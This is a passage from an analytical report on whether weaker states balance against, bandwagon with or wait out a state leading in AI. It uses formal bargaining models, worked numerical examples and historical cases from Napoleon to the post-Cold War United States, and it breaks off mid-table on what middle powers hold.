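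The leader in the running example has exactly 45% of all power, but it is far from safe if the outcome of war is uncertain. At a = 3, it would beat the other two combined only 35% of the time. Even if poor coordination reduced their strength by a fifth, the leader would win only 52% of the time, so opposing it would be risky but could succeed.

The curve could still be correct because of what the two weaker powers expect of each other. If the third power believes the second will give in, opposing the leader would mean fighting alone, with only an 8% chance of winning, so it gives in too. The second power may reason the same way about the third. A leader with less than half of all power could then win the support of both, although they would probably defeat it if each trusted the other to fight.

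Fiammenghi judges balancing by its effect on the leader's security rather than by how many states take part. Many smaller states sided with Napoleon, but Austria, Britain and Russia could still endanger France. By this standard, a leader that attracts a dozen weak partners may be less secure than one that persuades a single strong rival to stay neutral.

Fiammenghi also points out that a state can choose to stop growing before it provokes others. Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars very strong, but it chose to reinforce its power at sea instead of taking territory in Europe. This left it free to change partners. It worked with France to restrain Russia in the 1830s and with Russia to restrain France in 1840. A leader can also try to prevent opposition by giving potential opponents benefits they would lose by joining a coalition against it.

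### Conditions that favour each choice

The table lists the conditions under which each choice makes sense. Walt's, Schweller's and Fiammenghi's arguments are verbal theories supported by historical cases. The other entries come from formal models or the calculations for the running example.

| Condition | Choice it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The leader seems more dangerous than the second power | Balancing | Walt's theory of threats |
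| A stronger ally would take so much that its partner ends up with less | Balancing | Krainin |
| Outside changes in military power could make the current settlement unsafe | Balancing, which may also make bandwagoning more likely | Wagner |
| Either alliance might break, and the second power is closer to the third in size | Balancing | Niou and Zeigler |
| The winner of a war would absorb the loser's power | Balancing | Running example at a = 3 |
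| The leader offers gains that the third power wants | Bandwagoning | Schweller |
| A stronger ally would leave its partner with more, even after taking a larger share | Bandwagoning | Krainin |
| No coalition seems able to defeat the leader | Bandwagoning | Fiammenghi |
| The first war would seriously weaken the winner | Waiting | Running example at a = 3 |
| Allies fight poorly together | Waiting | Running example at a = 1 |

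## What happens when the leader's power is growing fast?

Suppose everyone expects the leader's share of power to rise from 45 to 60, while the second power's falls from 35 to 25 and the third power's from 20 to 15. This can happen even if the two weaker states are growing, as long as the leader grows faster. As before, the figures are the report's own illustrations, with a = 3 unless stated otherwise.

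### Selling support now or later

Before the leader grows, the third power has a swing value of 0.51. Afterwards, the leader wins with probability 0.96 if the third power helps it and 0.77 if the third power helps its rival, so the swing value is only 0.19. The third power's share of power has fallen by a quarter, but what it can demand for its support has fallen by more than three-fifths.

Most of what the leader would give the third power would be for not helping the second. Even without help, the leader would now have a 0.93 probability of beating the second power, so the third power's help would add only 0.03, compared with 0.18 before.

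The third power therefore does better to trade its support early, and it should also insist on receiving its share early. Suppose the leader promises it 0.51 of a later prize in return for help today. Once the leader has 60 units, the third power's threat to change sides is worth only 0.19. If the leader has already used the third power's help to defeat the second power, the third power has no other side to join. With 15 units against 60, it would win a war with probability below 0.02. The leader would no longer need the third power, though it might still honor the promise for the sake of its reputation with other states.

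### When the weaker powers would rather fight now

The second and third powers could instead attack together before the leader grows. Suppose there are two equally important periods, each with a prize worth 1, and all three states know how power will change. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes. If there is no war, the states divide the second prize according to what each side could then get by fighting. The two weaker powers can commit to sharing what they win, but the leader can't commit to being generous once it is stronger. This example leaves out the costs of war for now.

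| | Chance of beating the leader now | Chance later | Value of fighting now | Most they can get from peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second power alone | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Second and third powers together | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.29 | 1.23 |

The last column assumes that the leader gives up the whole first prize, and the two weaker powers together still do better by fighting. The leader could satisfy the second power alone with 0.57 of the first prize, because that power would also get 0.07 of the second prize. The possibility of a coalition therefore doubles what the leader's opponents can claim and raises it above the most the leader can credibly offer.

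This is a commitment problem. Both sides would avoid the losses from war if the leader gave up the first prize and another 0.06 of the second, but by the time the extra 0.06 was due, nobody could force the leader to hand it over.

The costs of war can close a gap of 0.06. If a war in either period would cost each state 0.05, the two weaker powers expect 1.19 from fighting now. If the leader could keep all the savings from avoiding war in the second period, the weaker powers would get at most 1.13 from peace and would still fight. If the two sides split those savings evenly, the weaker powers could get up to 1.20 from peace. The leader could then avoid war, but only by giving up 99% of the first prize.

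Decisiveness makes a larger difference. At a = 1, fighting now is worth 1.10 to the pair, and the leader can satisfy them with 0.70 of the first prize. The pair also has less to fear if the leader will grow less. At a = 3, a bargain is just possible if the leader's share will rise only to 57. When the two periods matter equally, a leader that already has half of all power can always offer its opponents enough to keep the peace, because they are no longer likely to win. The danger is greatest when a coalition could beat the leader today but soon won't be able to.

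Assuming equal periods may understate the problem. If the second period mattered more than about 2.7 times as much as the first, the leader couldn't buy off even the second power alone. A lead in AI that took three years to build and then lasted for decades would be well past that point.

Distrust between the two weaker powers helps the leader. If they would fight each other over the spoils, the third power expects only 0.10 of each prize from a joint attack, or 0.20 in total. The leader could give it that much of the first prize, give the second power 0.57, and still have some left. As in the static examples, though, the second power could win the third back by paying it before the war.

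### Slow growth and long futures

When the leader grows more slowly, the weaker powers lose less from each period of waiting. But Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that a slow shift can still cause war if it is persistent enough, and that the war may come only after some delay.

Suppose the leader's share rises from 45 to 50, 55 and 60 units over four equal periods. Fighting at once is worth 2.58 to the two weaker powers. If they wait one period, they will have an even chance of winning the three remaining prizes, which is worth 1.50. Even if they also received the whole first prize, waiting would be worth only 2.50, so they fight. If they had looked only one period ahead, they would have compared 1.29 from fighting with up to 1.50 from peace and seen no reason for war.

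Rivals may delay an attack if the leader's growth starts late. If the leader stays at 45 units for two periods and then jumps to 60, its rivals have no reason to attack in the first period, since they will be just as strong in the second. They attack in the second period, just before the jump. A long peace with a leader is therefore weak evidence that its rivals have accepted its rise.

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries with full information. Each country's military strength changes partly by chance, in a way that depends on how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads among them. This is because patient countries give more weight to the gains from removing a rival, which can outlast the war's costs.

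Among less patient countries, Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is easier to sustain when they are equally strong or when something preserves any inequalities between them. Neither condition holds when a leader grows from 45 units to 60. If its share stayed at 45 in both periods, the weaker powers would still expect 1.29 from fighting, but the leader could satisfy them with 0.65 of each prize and would have the same reason to give them that much in the second period as in the first. Krainin and Wiseman also find that changing the number of countries has no consistent effect on peace, so adding another AI power would not reliably make peace more or less likely.

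Niou and Ordeshook's static theorems assume a fixed total of resources, but they considered growth in a 1987 article. When states grow at different rates, the slower ones may form a preventive coalition, but a peaceful transfer of resources is an alternative. In the running example, the two weaker powers together have 55 of 100 units now and will have 40 later. Niou and Ordeshook assume that the stronger side always wins, so the two powers must act before the leader passes half.

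To rise from 45% to 60% of all resources, the leader must grow to 1.83 times its present size while the others stay the same. If it hands over about 10 of its 45 units now, and those units grow only as fast as the recipients' other resources, the two sides will end up equal. In the meantime, the leader would have only 35 units against 65, and its safety would depend on its rivals' fear of each other. It would surely prefer to promise to hand over 10 percentage points once it reaches 60%. But by then it could defeat all the others together, so they would be foolish to accept that promise.

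### When the coalition is what changes the balance

A coalition takes time to build. Its members must negotiate and ratify a treaty, and their forces must learn to work together. While they do this, the leader is the state that expects to lose power, and it may attack to stop them.

*Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) models this with two prospective allies and a state they both oppose, the target. In each period, the allies try to complete their alliance and succeed with probability r. If they fail, the target can attack, which prevents the alliance from ever forming. The allies can offer the target concessions to keep the peace, but they can't promise to continue them once the alliance is complete.

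The target attacks if r, the speed at which the alliance forms, is greater than (1 − δ)(1 − w) / (δ(w − w′)). Here w is what the target expects from war before the alliance is complete, and w′ is what it expects afterwards. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. An alliance is therefore more likely to provoke an attack if it forms quickly or would greatly weaken the target.

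In the running example, suppose the leader is the target and the third power is trying to ally with the second. At a = 3, with a war cost of 0.05, the leader expects 0.63 from war before the alliance is complete and 0.30 afterwards. If δ is 0.9, the leader attacks when the allies have more than a 13% chance of completing the alliance in each period.

Suppose the chance is only 10%. To keep the peace, the allies let the leader have 0.92 of each period's prize until the alliance is ready, when the leader's share drops to 0.30. Without the alliance, the leader would have had 0.63 throughout. The early concessions offset nearly all of the allies' later gains. The second power's average expected payoff, with later periods counting for less, rises only from 0.37 to 0.40, before subtracting the effort of building the alliance.

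| Chance of completing the alliance in each period | Probability of war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

If the chance of completing the alliance in each period is above 13%, no concession is large enough, and war follows if the first attempt fails. The probability of war therefore jumps at 13% and then falls as that chance rises. By Benson and Smith's formulas, the second power would rather have a 13% chance than any chance between 13% and about 33%. It may slow the alliance down, or it may try to complete it before the leader can react, as France and Russia did in 1894 by making their alliance against Germany in secret.

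The allies can also limit how much they will do for each other. If the third power commits only 10 of its 20 units, the leader expects 0.45 from war after the alliance is complete instead of 0.30, and the allies can have up to a 23% chance of completing it in each period without provoking an attack. Calling the alliance defensive would not rule out an attack. As Benson and Smith explain, even a defensive alliance takes away the target's ability to use force later, so the target may attack before the alliance is complete.

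The model assumes that nothing except the alliance changes the balance of power. If the leader is also growing, a coalition that forms slowly enough to avoid provoking it may form too slowly to restrain it. With a 10% chance of completion each period, the alliance would take ten periods to complete on average. If the leader grew from 45 units to 60 in that time, the finished alliance would beat it with probability 0.23 instead of 0.65.

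Benson and Smith's main example of a peaceful bargain is the reunification of Germany in 1990. The Soviet Union had about 400,000 troops in East Germany and opposed a united Germany joining NATO. West Germany agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and provided large loans, while the Western allies accepted a slow Soviet withdrawal and limits on NATO forces in the east. Georgia is their contrasting case. In April 2008, NATO declared that Georgia would become a member and planned to revisit the question in December, but Russia invaded in August.

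Both cases fit the model, but they don't show how much the prospect of an alliance mattered. Georgia was already in conflict with two separatist regions, and Russia might have intervened there without any plan for NATO membership. Benson and Smith also looked at wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that states had started them to prevent an alliance. They attribute this to concessions, careful limits and alliances that were complete before anyone could attack. But such wars would also be rare if most states thought that a new alliance against them was less dangerous than a war.

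### Agreeing to grow less

In the two-period example, the states bargain over the prizes but treat the leader's growth as fixed. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a growing state would not offer to give up some of its future power. In his model of two fully informed states, each offer divides both the prize and the military resources that would decide a later war. War never occurs, no matter how quickly power would otherwise have shifted. A state that has given up resources cannot make large demands later, so its rival doesn't have to trust its intentions.

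The table shows how much of the first prize the leader in the example must give the two weaker powers if it also accepts a limit on its growth.

| Leader's power share in the second period | Weaker powers' joint chance of winning then | Share of the first prize they require |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.23 | 1.06 (impossible) |
| 57 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In each of the three feasible cases, the leader gets a total of 0.71 from the two prizes. Accepting a stricter limit does not reduce this total, because the leader's opponents demand less now when they expect more later. The leader also avoids the costs of war.

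States have made agreements of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and Japan was expanding its own fleet. At Washington in 1922, all three agreed with France and Italy to limit their navies, which led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that explicit agreements account for only a small part of such restraint, because states often limit their growth without one when they expect it to provoke a reaction. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's for this reason.

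An agreement to grow less has to cover something that a government controls. The Political Violence at a Glance blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the rapid economic growth of Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran's nuclear programme. The United States never treated the growth of Japan or Germany as a security threat, and neither country chose to build a powerful military. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position. An AI leader's growth would probably be both economic and military. Its government could limit military uses of AI or the size of data centres, but would find it much harder to hold back an economy that AI was making more productive.

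Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which bargaining over power can fail. One is that a state that gives up power to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against every other state. He illustrates this with a growing state that has separate disputes with two rivals, and he rules out alliances to keep the model simple.

Suppose the growing state has a 60% chance of defeating its declining rival now. If it makes peace by conceding power, its other rival will later have a 60% chance of beating it. That chance falls to 30% if the growing state fights and wins, and rises to 70% if it fights and loses. Fighting therefore gives the other rival an average chance of 46%, 14 points lower than after a concession. By Chadefaux's formula, if the two periods matter equally, the growing state prefers war when the combined cost of fighting the declining rival is below 0.14. More rivals can make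 a concession even more damaging.

A second difficulty arises when the same thing provides both income and power, as territory does. Fearon found that two states could still avoid war in that case, but he assumed that they cared equally about the future. Chadefaux shows that war can occur if the growing state is less patient than the declining one. The declining state wants large concessions now to protect its future, while the growing state cares too much about its present income to make them. He suggests that China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Computing power could create the same problem, since a leader that gave up data centres would also lose their commercial output.

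Some kinds of power also come in large steps. A state considering its first nuclear weapon must either forgo it, and perhaps feel threatened itself, or acquire it and alarm its rival, with no option in between. If an AI system suddenly gave the leader a decisive ability, such as a way to disable its rivals' defences, a gradual limit would be similarly hard to design.

*Negotiating Power*, an earlier dissertation by Chadefaux (2009), examined the opposite motive, in which a state fights to gain resources that will help it in later bargaining. He found that this leads to war only if the extra resources bring increasing returns, so that each addition raises the state's power by more than the last. In the running example at a = 3, the leader's chance against the other two combined rises in this way only until the leader has half of all power. A leader just below half would therefore have more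 reason to fight for more chips or factories than one already far ahead.

### What could make the leader's promise last?

A solution must give the weaker powers something in the second period that they could not get by threatening war then. In the two-period example, before costs, this is only 0.06 of the second prize, but the leader must also give up all of the first prize.

The leader could offer the other powers lasting assets. A factory or a supply of chips on the recipient's own territory can still be useful after the leader has grown stronger, while access to a service the leader can switch off still depends on the leader keeping a promise. The recipient must be able to operate the asset without the leader's help and protect it from seizure, and the asset must stay useful as technology advances. If it would lose half its value between the two periods, the leader would have to hand over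 twice as much.

Assets that add to the recipients' power are particularly effective. Moving three units of second-period power to the opponents would reduce the leader's share from 60 to 57, enough to make a bargain possible. But the leader would be arming states that might still attack it before it had grown. The leader would be safer delivering assets that take time to become useful, such as a factory that will open when it expects to be stronger.

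The compensation may come from a weaker power instead of the leader. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the powers restored the balance in 1772 by taking territory from Poland, which compensated Austria for Russia's gains. A third power should be wary of an agreement between its stronger neighbours that is meant to keep them equal.

The leader and the other powers could also share control over something the leader needs to grow. France, West Germany and four other countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, when coal and steel were essential for war. Its High Authority could monitor production and fine members that broke the rules. It could not physically enforce its decisions, but its monitoring could give the other members early warning of rearmament. The Community also allowed the German economy to grow, which made it easier to accept than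 the limits imposed on Germany after the First World War.

Shared control requires an input that the leader can't replace or hide, inspectors who would notice a violation, and partners willing to act on the inspectors' reports. The warning must also arrive in time. If the two weaker powers learned of a violation when the leader had 50 units, they would still have an even chance of winning a war. At 60 units, their chance of winning would be 0.23, and the leader might reasonably expect them to do nothing.

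Sharing control over knowledge is harder than sharing control over coal. If a leader closes a data centre, its engineers still know how to train a better model. Chadefaux thinks this kind of problem is less serious than it appears, because intangible strengths such as skill and determination matter mostly in combination with material ones. His argument applies to AI as long as advanced systems need large amounts of specialised hardware. It would be much weaker if new algorithms let the leader gain the same power with hardware that nobody was monitoring.

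The leader could also make concessions in stages, accepting a limit or handing over an asset at each step of its growth, while its opponents kept the ability to respond if it missed one. The early steps are the most important, because that is when the weaker powers have the most future prizes at stake. In the four-period example, the weaker powers attack if the leader will go from 45 units to 50 in the second period. If it will reach only 49, a bargain is just possible, even if it later grows to 55 and 60.

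Staging therefore requires a leader that can control its pace and opponents that can verify it. A change of government can also break the sequence. After Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed another naval agreement in 1930, many right-wing politicians and army officers saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him. A weaker power counting on another decade of concessions would be depending on leaders who had not yet taken office.

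The third power could likewise provide its support one year at a time and require payment before each renewal. This would protect it from helping first and never being paid. But each renewal would bring in less as the leader grew, so it would be worth committing for longer in return for a large advance payment.

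## How often have states combined against a leading power?

States have combined against leading powers often enough for the threat to be real, but far less regularly than Waltz's theory implies. Much depends on the kind of leader. In modern Europe, great powers repeatedly joined forces against the state with the strongest army, but rarely against the state with the strongest navy. In several older systems, one state came to dominate the rest before its neighbours could stop it.

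### Armies and navies

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise their earlier finding that great powers in Europe systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that.

The pattern at sea was almost the reverse. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared the European system with the global maritime system over five centuries and found that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when maritime power was more concentrated. Alliances with the leader were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

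Levy and Thompson attribute this to what each kind of leader can do to other states. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and wants access to markets more than it wants another great power's land. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion much more. In 1915, the writer Norman Angell used the same reasoning to explain why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism".

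A land power may also join the leading sea power to get help against a dangerous neighbour, benefit from the leader's trade, or share the gains of a war that the leader seems likely to win. Austria, Prussia and Russia all fought Napoleon in alliance with Britain, which had the world's strongest navy.

That case also shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. It counts as an alliance with the leading sea power, but fear of France could explain it entirely. To know how much Britain gained from being a sea power, we would need to see how the same states treated it when no land power threatened them. There were also only a handful of leading sea powers in those five centuries, including the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, so there are far fewer independent cases than alliances.

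States have sometimes formed coalitions against a sea power. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain during the American War of Independence. In 1780, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect their shipping from the British navy. These states were mostly contesting colonies and trade, where a dominant navy could hurt them.

The difference between the two kinds of leader could matter a lot in bargaining. In the earlier bidding example at a = 3, the leader's share rose from 0.35 to 0.45 when the third power's dislike of the second power was equivalent to 0.10 of the prize. A distant leader may get that advantage without doing anything if its main rival has a large army next door to the third power.

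### When one state came to dominate the rest

Most of what scholars believe about balancing comes from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examines whether those beliefs hold elsewhere, using eight case studies. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

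Kaufman and colleagues defined balancing strictly, counting an action only if it aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that allies with this potential hegemon against a more threatening local rival is therefore bandwagoning, as it would be for Waltz. But they accepted either of two results as support for balance-of-power theory. Either power stayed divided among two or more major states or, if it didn't, states had at least tried to balance by making alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods.

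Hegemony was the usual outcome in the cases Kaufman and colleagues studied, and they discuss several reasons why balancing might fail to prevent it. States may leave others to confront the threat, or disagree about which of several ambitious powers is the most dangerous. A coalition against an old hegemon can also make it easier for a new one to emerge. Conquerors made these problems worse by offering some neighbours a share of the gains and by bribing officials in others.

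Under the ratio formula with a = 3, a leader can gain a lot by keeping its opponents apart. Suppose a leader with 30 units of power faces seven states with 10 each. If all seven fight together, the leader wins with probability 0.07. If it can fight them one at a time, it has a 0.78 chance of beating all seven. The chance rises to 0.93 if it absorbs the power of each state it defeats.

The seven states also have little time to react. A coalition of all seven would have a 93% chance of winning before the leader's first conquest. That chance would fall to 77% for the remaining six states after the first conquest, and to 50% after the second.

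Conquerors' ability to absorb power in this way has varied a great deal. In agricultural societies, power and wealth came directly from land, so a larger state was usually stronger. An empire also needed good administration to tax and govern what it had taken. Scholars disagree about whether conquest still pays in modern economies.

Kaufman and colleagues also describe forces that hinder a conqueror. An expanding empire meets new opponents at its borders, as happened in Europe when Russia and later the United States entered the contest. People with a strong local identity are harder to rule. Rivals can copy the leader's weapons and institutions, though powerful groups at home may block the reforms this requires.

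The case studies can refute the claim that balancing always works, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because the book by design leaves out modern Europe, where balancing has its best record, and includes several systems that are famous because they ended in an empire. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that the evidence weighs strongly against the idea that a balance is the normal condition of international politics. He also argued for separating theories about why states balance from theories about why power ends up evenly divided, since states may try hard to balance and still lose.

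In China's Three Kingdoms, one of the three-power systems that Motin studies, Wu and Shu were usually allies against Wei, the strongest. In 219, Wu broke the alliance to seize a province from Shu while Shu's army was fighting Wei. They later renewed the alliance, which held for about forty years. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu sent troops to help Shu. Once Shu had surrendered, Wu tried to take some of its territory before Wei could. The dynasty that replaced Wei conquered Wu in 280.

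Motin argues that this kind of scramble is typical when one of three powers suddenly declines, with the other two racing to take what they can from it. In the models described earlier, the third power often worries that its ally will attack it after a victory, but Wu's behaviour suggests that it should also worry about an attack after a defeat.

### Why no coalition formed against the United States

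The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without a military equal. Waltz expected other states to balance against it eventually, and in 2000 he called its dominance "unnatural". Some governments disliked that dominance. In 1999, the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that the whole of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. But France stayed in its alliance with the United States, and no great powers formed a military coalition against the United States.

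According to the political scientist Layne, scholars who favoured American primacy gave two main reasons why other states would not try to match American power. They argued that the United States was too powerful for others to have a realistic hope of matching it, and that its leadership was benevolent enough that they had no reason to try. William Wohlforth made the case about power in the most detail. *Unrest Assured* recounts his argument that no state would be able to challenge the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. He thought this gave other states an incentive to cooperate with it.

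The argument holds only if the lead is very large. In the earlier examples at a = 3, a leader with 70 units would almost certainly beat the other two powers combined, but one with 45 units would probably lose to them.

Levy and Thompson do not think the lack of a coalition against the United States needs explaining. They see the country as a sea power that later added command of the air and space, and they would not expect states to combine against such a power. The years after 1991 also help with the problem raised by the wars against Napoleon, because fear of a dominant land power can't explain why so many states stayed close to the United States after the Soviet Union had gone, though some still feared a neighbour.

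Other scholars, including Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, replied that states were already resisting through "soft balancing", meaning measures short of a military alliance that were intended to discourage the United States from acting alone. Turkey's refusal in 2003 to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory is a plausible example. According to Kaufman and colleagues, critics such as Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that soft balancing was just a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction.

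Such resistance mostly raises the leader's cost of war, whereas a military coalition lowers its chance of winning. Suppose obstruction raised the leader's cost in the running example from 0.05 to 0.09. If the two rivals split the savings from peace evenly, the leader's share would fall by 0.02. If a third power fought on the second's side, the leader's chance of winning at a = 3 would fall by 0.33.

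More recently, some scholars have described cooperation between China and Russia as a balancing coalition. *Smart Balancers Kill Many Birds with Few Stones* (*Naval War College Review*, 2023) argues that a coalition facing stronger opponents has to keep the costs and risks of balancing low. It presents Chinese and Russian cooperation at sea as an example, because the risk of escalation is relatively low there.

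Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth still argue that the United States can balance any one country more easily than that country can balance the United States. A reply from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, accepts this point but argues that the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and that the constraints the United States now faces show that the world no longer has a single dominant power. That may be a reasonable way to classify the system, but intensity matters a great deal for leverage, since a coalition that barely changes the odds of a war has little effect on what the leader can demand.

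The timing of this cooperation doesn't show why it was absent earlier. If other states had been waiting until the American lead was small enough to challenge, balancing should have grown as that lead shrank. If they had felt safe, it should have grown when they began to feel threatened. China became much stronger while its disputes with the United States became more serious, so both explanations predict much the same timing.

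### Who joins wars?

Great-power coalitions are rare, so it is difficult to learn much by counting them. *What Makes a World War?* (Ruggiero 2023) instead uses 2,436 militarised disputes from 1816 to 2014, ranging from quarrels over fishing to the world wars. Most involved only two countries and killed nobody, but the disputes that stayed peaceful are still useful because they show when states chose not to attack.

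Ruggiero first models how countries decide whether to fight. One country may attack a rival or keep the peace. If it attacks, every other country decides whether to join, without knowing how much fighting would hurt the others. Each weighs how much it would improve its side's chances, and what it would gain from victory, against the penalty for fighting on the losing side. Countries may also care about the welfare of those they trade with. He then estimates the gains, penalties and concern for trading partners that best match the decisions in the data.

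The data list the countries that fought, but not those that considered fighting and stayed out. Ruggiero treats countries that border the participants, and major powers anywhere, as potential joiners. He puts a potential joiner that did not fight on the attacker's side only if it had a military alliance with the attacker or a recognised rivalry with the target. Otherwise, he puts it on the target's side.

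He finds that wars tend to be larger when power is more unequal, and that this is due to bandwagoning. As the gap grows, countries on the stronger side become more willing to fight. The result is consistent with states being willing to join a war to balance against a strong attacker, since the prospect of their joining can prevent the war.

A hypothetical case shows how badly this can distort a historical record. Suppose the leader holds 0.56 of the prize and decides at a = 3 whether to attack the second power, with a war cost of 0.05. In a third of cases the third power would help the leader, in a third it would stay out, and in a third it would help the second power. The leader expects 0.81, 0.63 and 0.30 from attacking in these cases, so it attacks only in the first two, where it expects more than the 0.56 it already holds. The third power therefore joins the leader in half of the resulting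 wars and never opposes the leader in any of them, although it was equally likely to help either side.

Ruggiero also finds that what states fight for has changed. In the nineteenth century, victory usually benefited every country on the winning side, whether or not it had fought. After the Cold War, almost all the gains went to those that fought. This change could affect whether states join the strong. To illustrate with his payoff formula, suppose the third power gains 0.20 if it fights and wins, and loses 0.10 if it fights on the losing side. If it stays out and its side wins, it gets either 90% or 10% of the 0.20. The table shows how much it gains by joining at a = 3, before subtracting its own cost of fighting and without counting its economic ties.

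| Power shares | Side the third power favours | Bystanders get 90% of the gain | Bystanders get 10% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | Leader | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| 45, 35, 20 | Second power | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| 60, 25, 15 | Leader | 0.021 | 0.171 |
| 60, 25, 15 | Second power | −0.044 | −0.033 |

As the leader grows, its supporters become less eager to fight if bystanders get most of the benefit, because the leader will probably win without their help. They become more eager if only fighters benefit. Supporters of the second power become less eager in both cases. A strong leader that wants other states to join its war should therefore reserve the rewards for those that fight.

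Two features of Ruggiero's design call for caution. He fixes each country's side in advance, so bandwagoning here means fighting harder for a strong friend rather than switching to the strong side, which is the choice that matters most to a third power deciding between two bidders. His rule for assigning sides also treats an indifferent neighbour as a supporter of the target who failed to help it. If attackers are usually stronger than their targets, this could make states look less willing to oppose the strong than they are.

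### Do people foresee that they could be next?

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a weak state refuses to help an ally remove the leader because the ally would then remove the weak state too. We can't easily learn from the historical record whether real decision-makers think this far ahead, but we can test this in an experiment.

*Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc 2016) studies games in which players with unequal power form coalitions to win a prize. The coalition with the most power wins and divides the prize among its members, who may later form new coalitions. A player who looks only one step ahead will choose the coalition that gives it the largest immediate share, while a strategic player also considers whether that coalition will last.

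In the running example, if the stronger side always wins and allies divide the prize in proportion to their power, helping the second power remove the leader would at first raise the third power's share from 0.20 to 0.36. A short-sighted third power would therefore help, but a far-sighted one would refuse for fear that the second power would remove it next.

In a simplified version of the game, Jandoc found that players generally chose coalitions rationally, especially when they knew that many of their opponents were playing short-sightedly at the start. With experience, players became more strategic and their behaviour moved closer to the model's predictions.

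This suggests that the fear of being next protects a leader less when its opponents are inexperienced. Laboratory players can learn over several rounds of the same game, but governments may face a given leader only once. Governments do have expert advisers and much more at stake, so they may reason better than the players did in their first rounds. Still, a leader takes a risk if it relies on its rivals' foresight, because the second power may need only one short-sighted partner.

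In another part of his work, Jandoc lets a player's power change with its share of the winnings. In some cases, a coalition could not be relied on to last unless he restricted either the players' power or the coalitions they could make. Allies might face this problem if victory brought them unequal shares of something that produces power, such as chip factories.

### Is an AI leader more like a conqueror or a trader?

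The historical evidence suggests that states are more likely to combine against a leader if they expect it to take their territory or control their governments. An AI leader could look like a trading sea power at first. It would earn money by selling services abroad and have little need for foreign farmland. Other states could gain from its technology, much as they gained from trade with Britain.

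However, the threat from a navy is limited in ways that the threat from AI may not be. British ships could blockade a port but not occupy Moscow. A lead in AI could strengthen a state's army as well as its navy, and might let it disrupt another state's institutions without sending troops. If so, other states could fear for their independence even if the leader had never invaded anyone.

Distance may also do less to protect an AI leader from opposing coalitions. According to the balance-of-power theory that Kaufman and colleagues test, a potential hegemon's neighbours should be the most likely to balance because they are the easiest to attack. But how much distance matters depends on technology. The Aegean hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, while Rome could move easily across the whole Mediterranean. Cyberattacks can reach distant countries as easily as near ones, so an AI leader far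 from other states might lose some of the advantage that distance gave Britain and the United States.

Sea powers have also coerced other states. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) begin a study of sea power with Pericles, the Athenian leader, who claimed that Athens's naval skill was more useful on land than Sparta's military skill was at sea. Athens used its fleet to collect tribute from its allies and to punish those that tried to leave. A coalition led by Sparta and later financed by Persia defeated Athens in 404 BC. Britain was more careful with other great powers, but it conquered much of Asia and Africa. Levy and Thompson's own claim covers only the sovereignty of leading powers in more developed regions. A weak state has less reason to assume that a trading leader will leave it alone.

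Trade alone may not protect an AI leader much. Ruggiero used his model to estimate how the risk of a war over Taiwan would change as international trade fell, down to zero. War became more likely and involved more countries, but only marginally. If that result applies more widely, sea powers probably owed their relative safety more to their limited ability to invade than to the trade they offered.

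The best evidence of which pattern an AI leader will follow is how it treats a state that refuses its terms. If the state loses access to a service but can still buy from someone else, the leader resembles a trader. If the leader uses its systems to disable the state's defences or change its government, other states have reason to respond as earlier states did to Europe's conquerors. Spending on military forces, especially those that could seize and hold territory, is also informative. National AI programmes are harder to interpret, because a government might start one for economic reasons or to reduce its dependence on the leader.

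Alliances could provide a later test. If more states align with the leader as its lead grows, that would fit the record of sea powers, although the states might be aligning because resistance seemed hopeless. The absence of a coalition early on would be weak evidence either way, because Europe's great powers did not combine against leading land powers until one came close to dominating the continent.

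## What can middle powers sell to an AI leader?

In the bidding example, the third power sells all of its support at once. Real middle powers hold specific things that an AI leader wants, such as machines for making chips, or land with enough electricity for a data centre. These give their owners the most leverage when the leader would lose a lot without them, could not replace them soon, and would suffer if the second power got them. If the second power has no use for something, its owner can bargain only with the leader. In late 2026, the leader is the United States and the second power is China.

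### What middle powers hold

The replacement times in the table are this report's rough judgements, except the figure for data centres. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave that figure in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

| What the leader needs | Main holders | Time to replace | Could China use it instead? |
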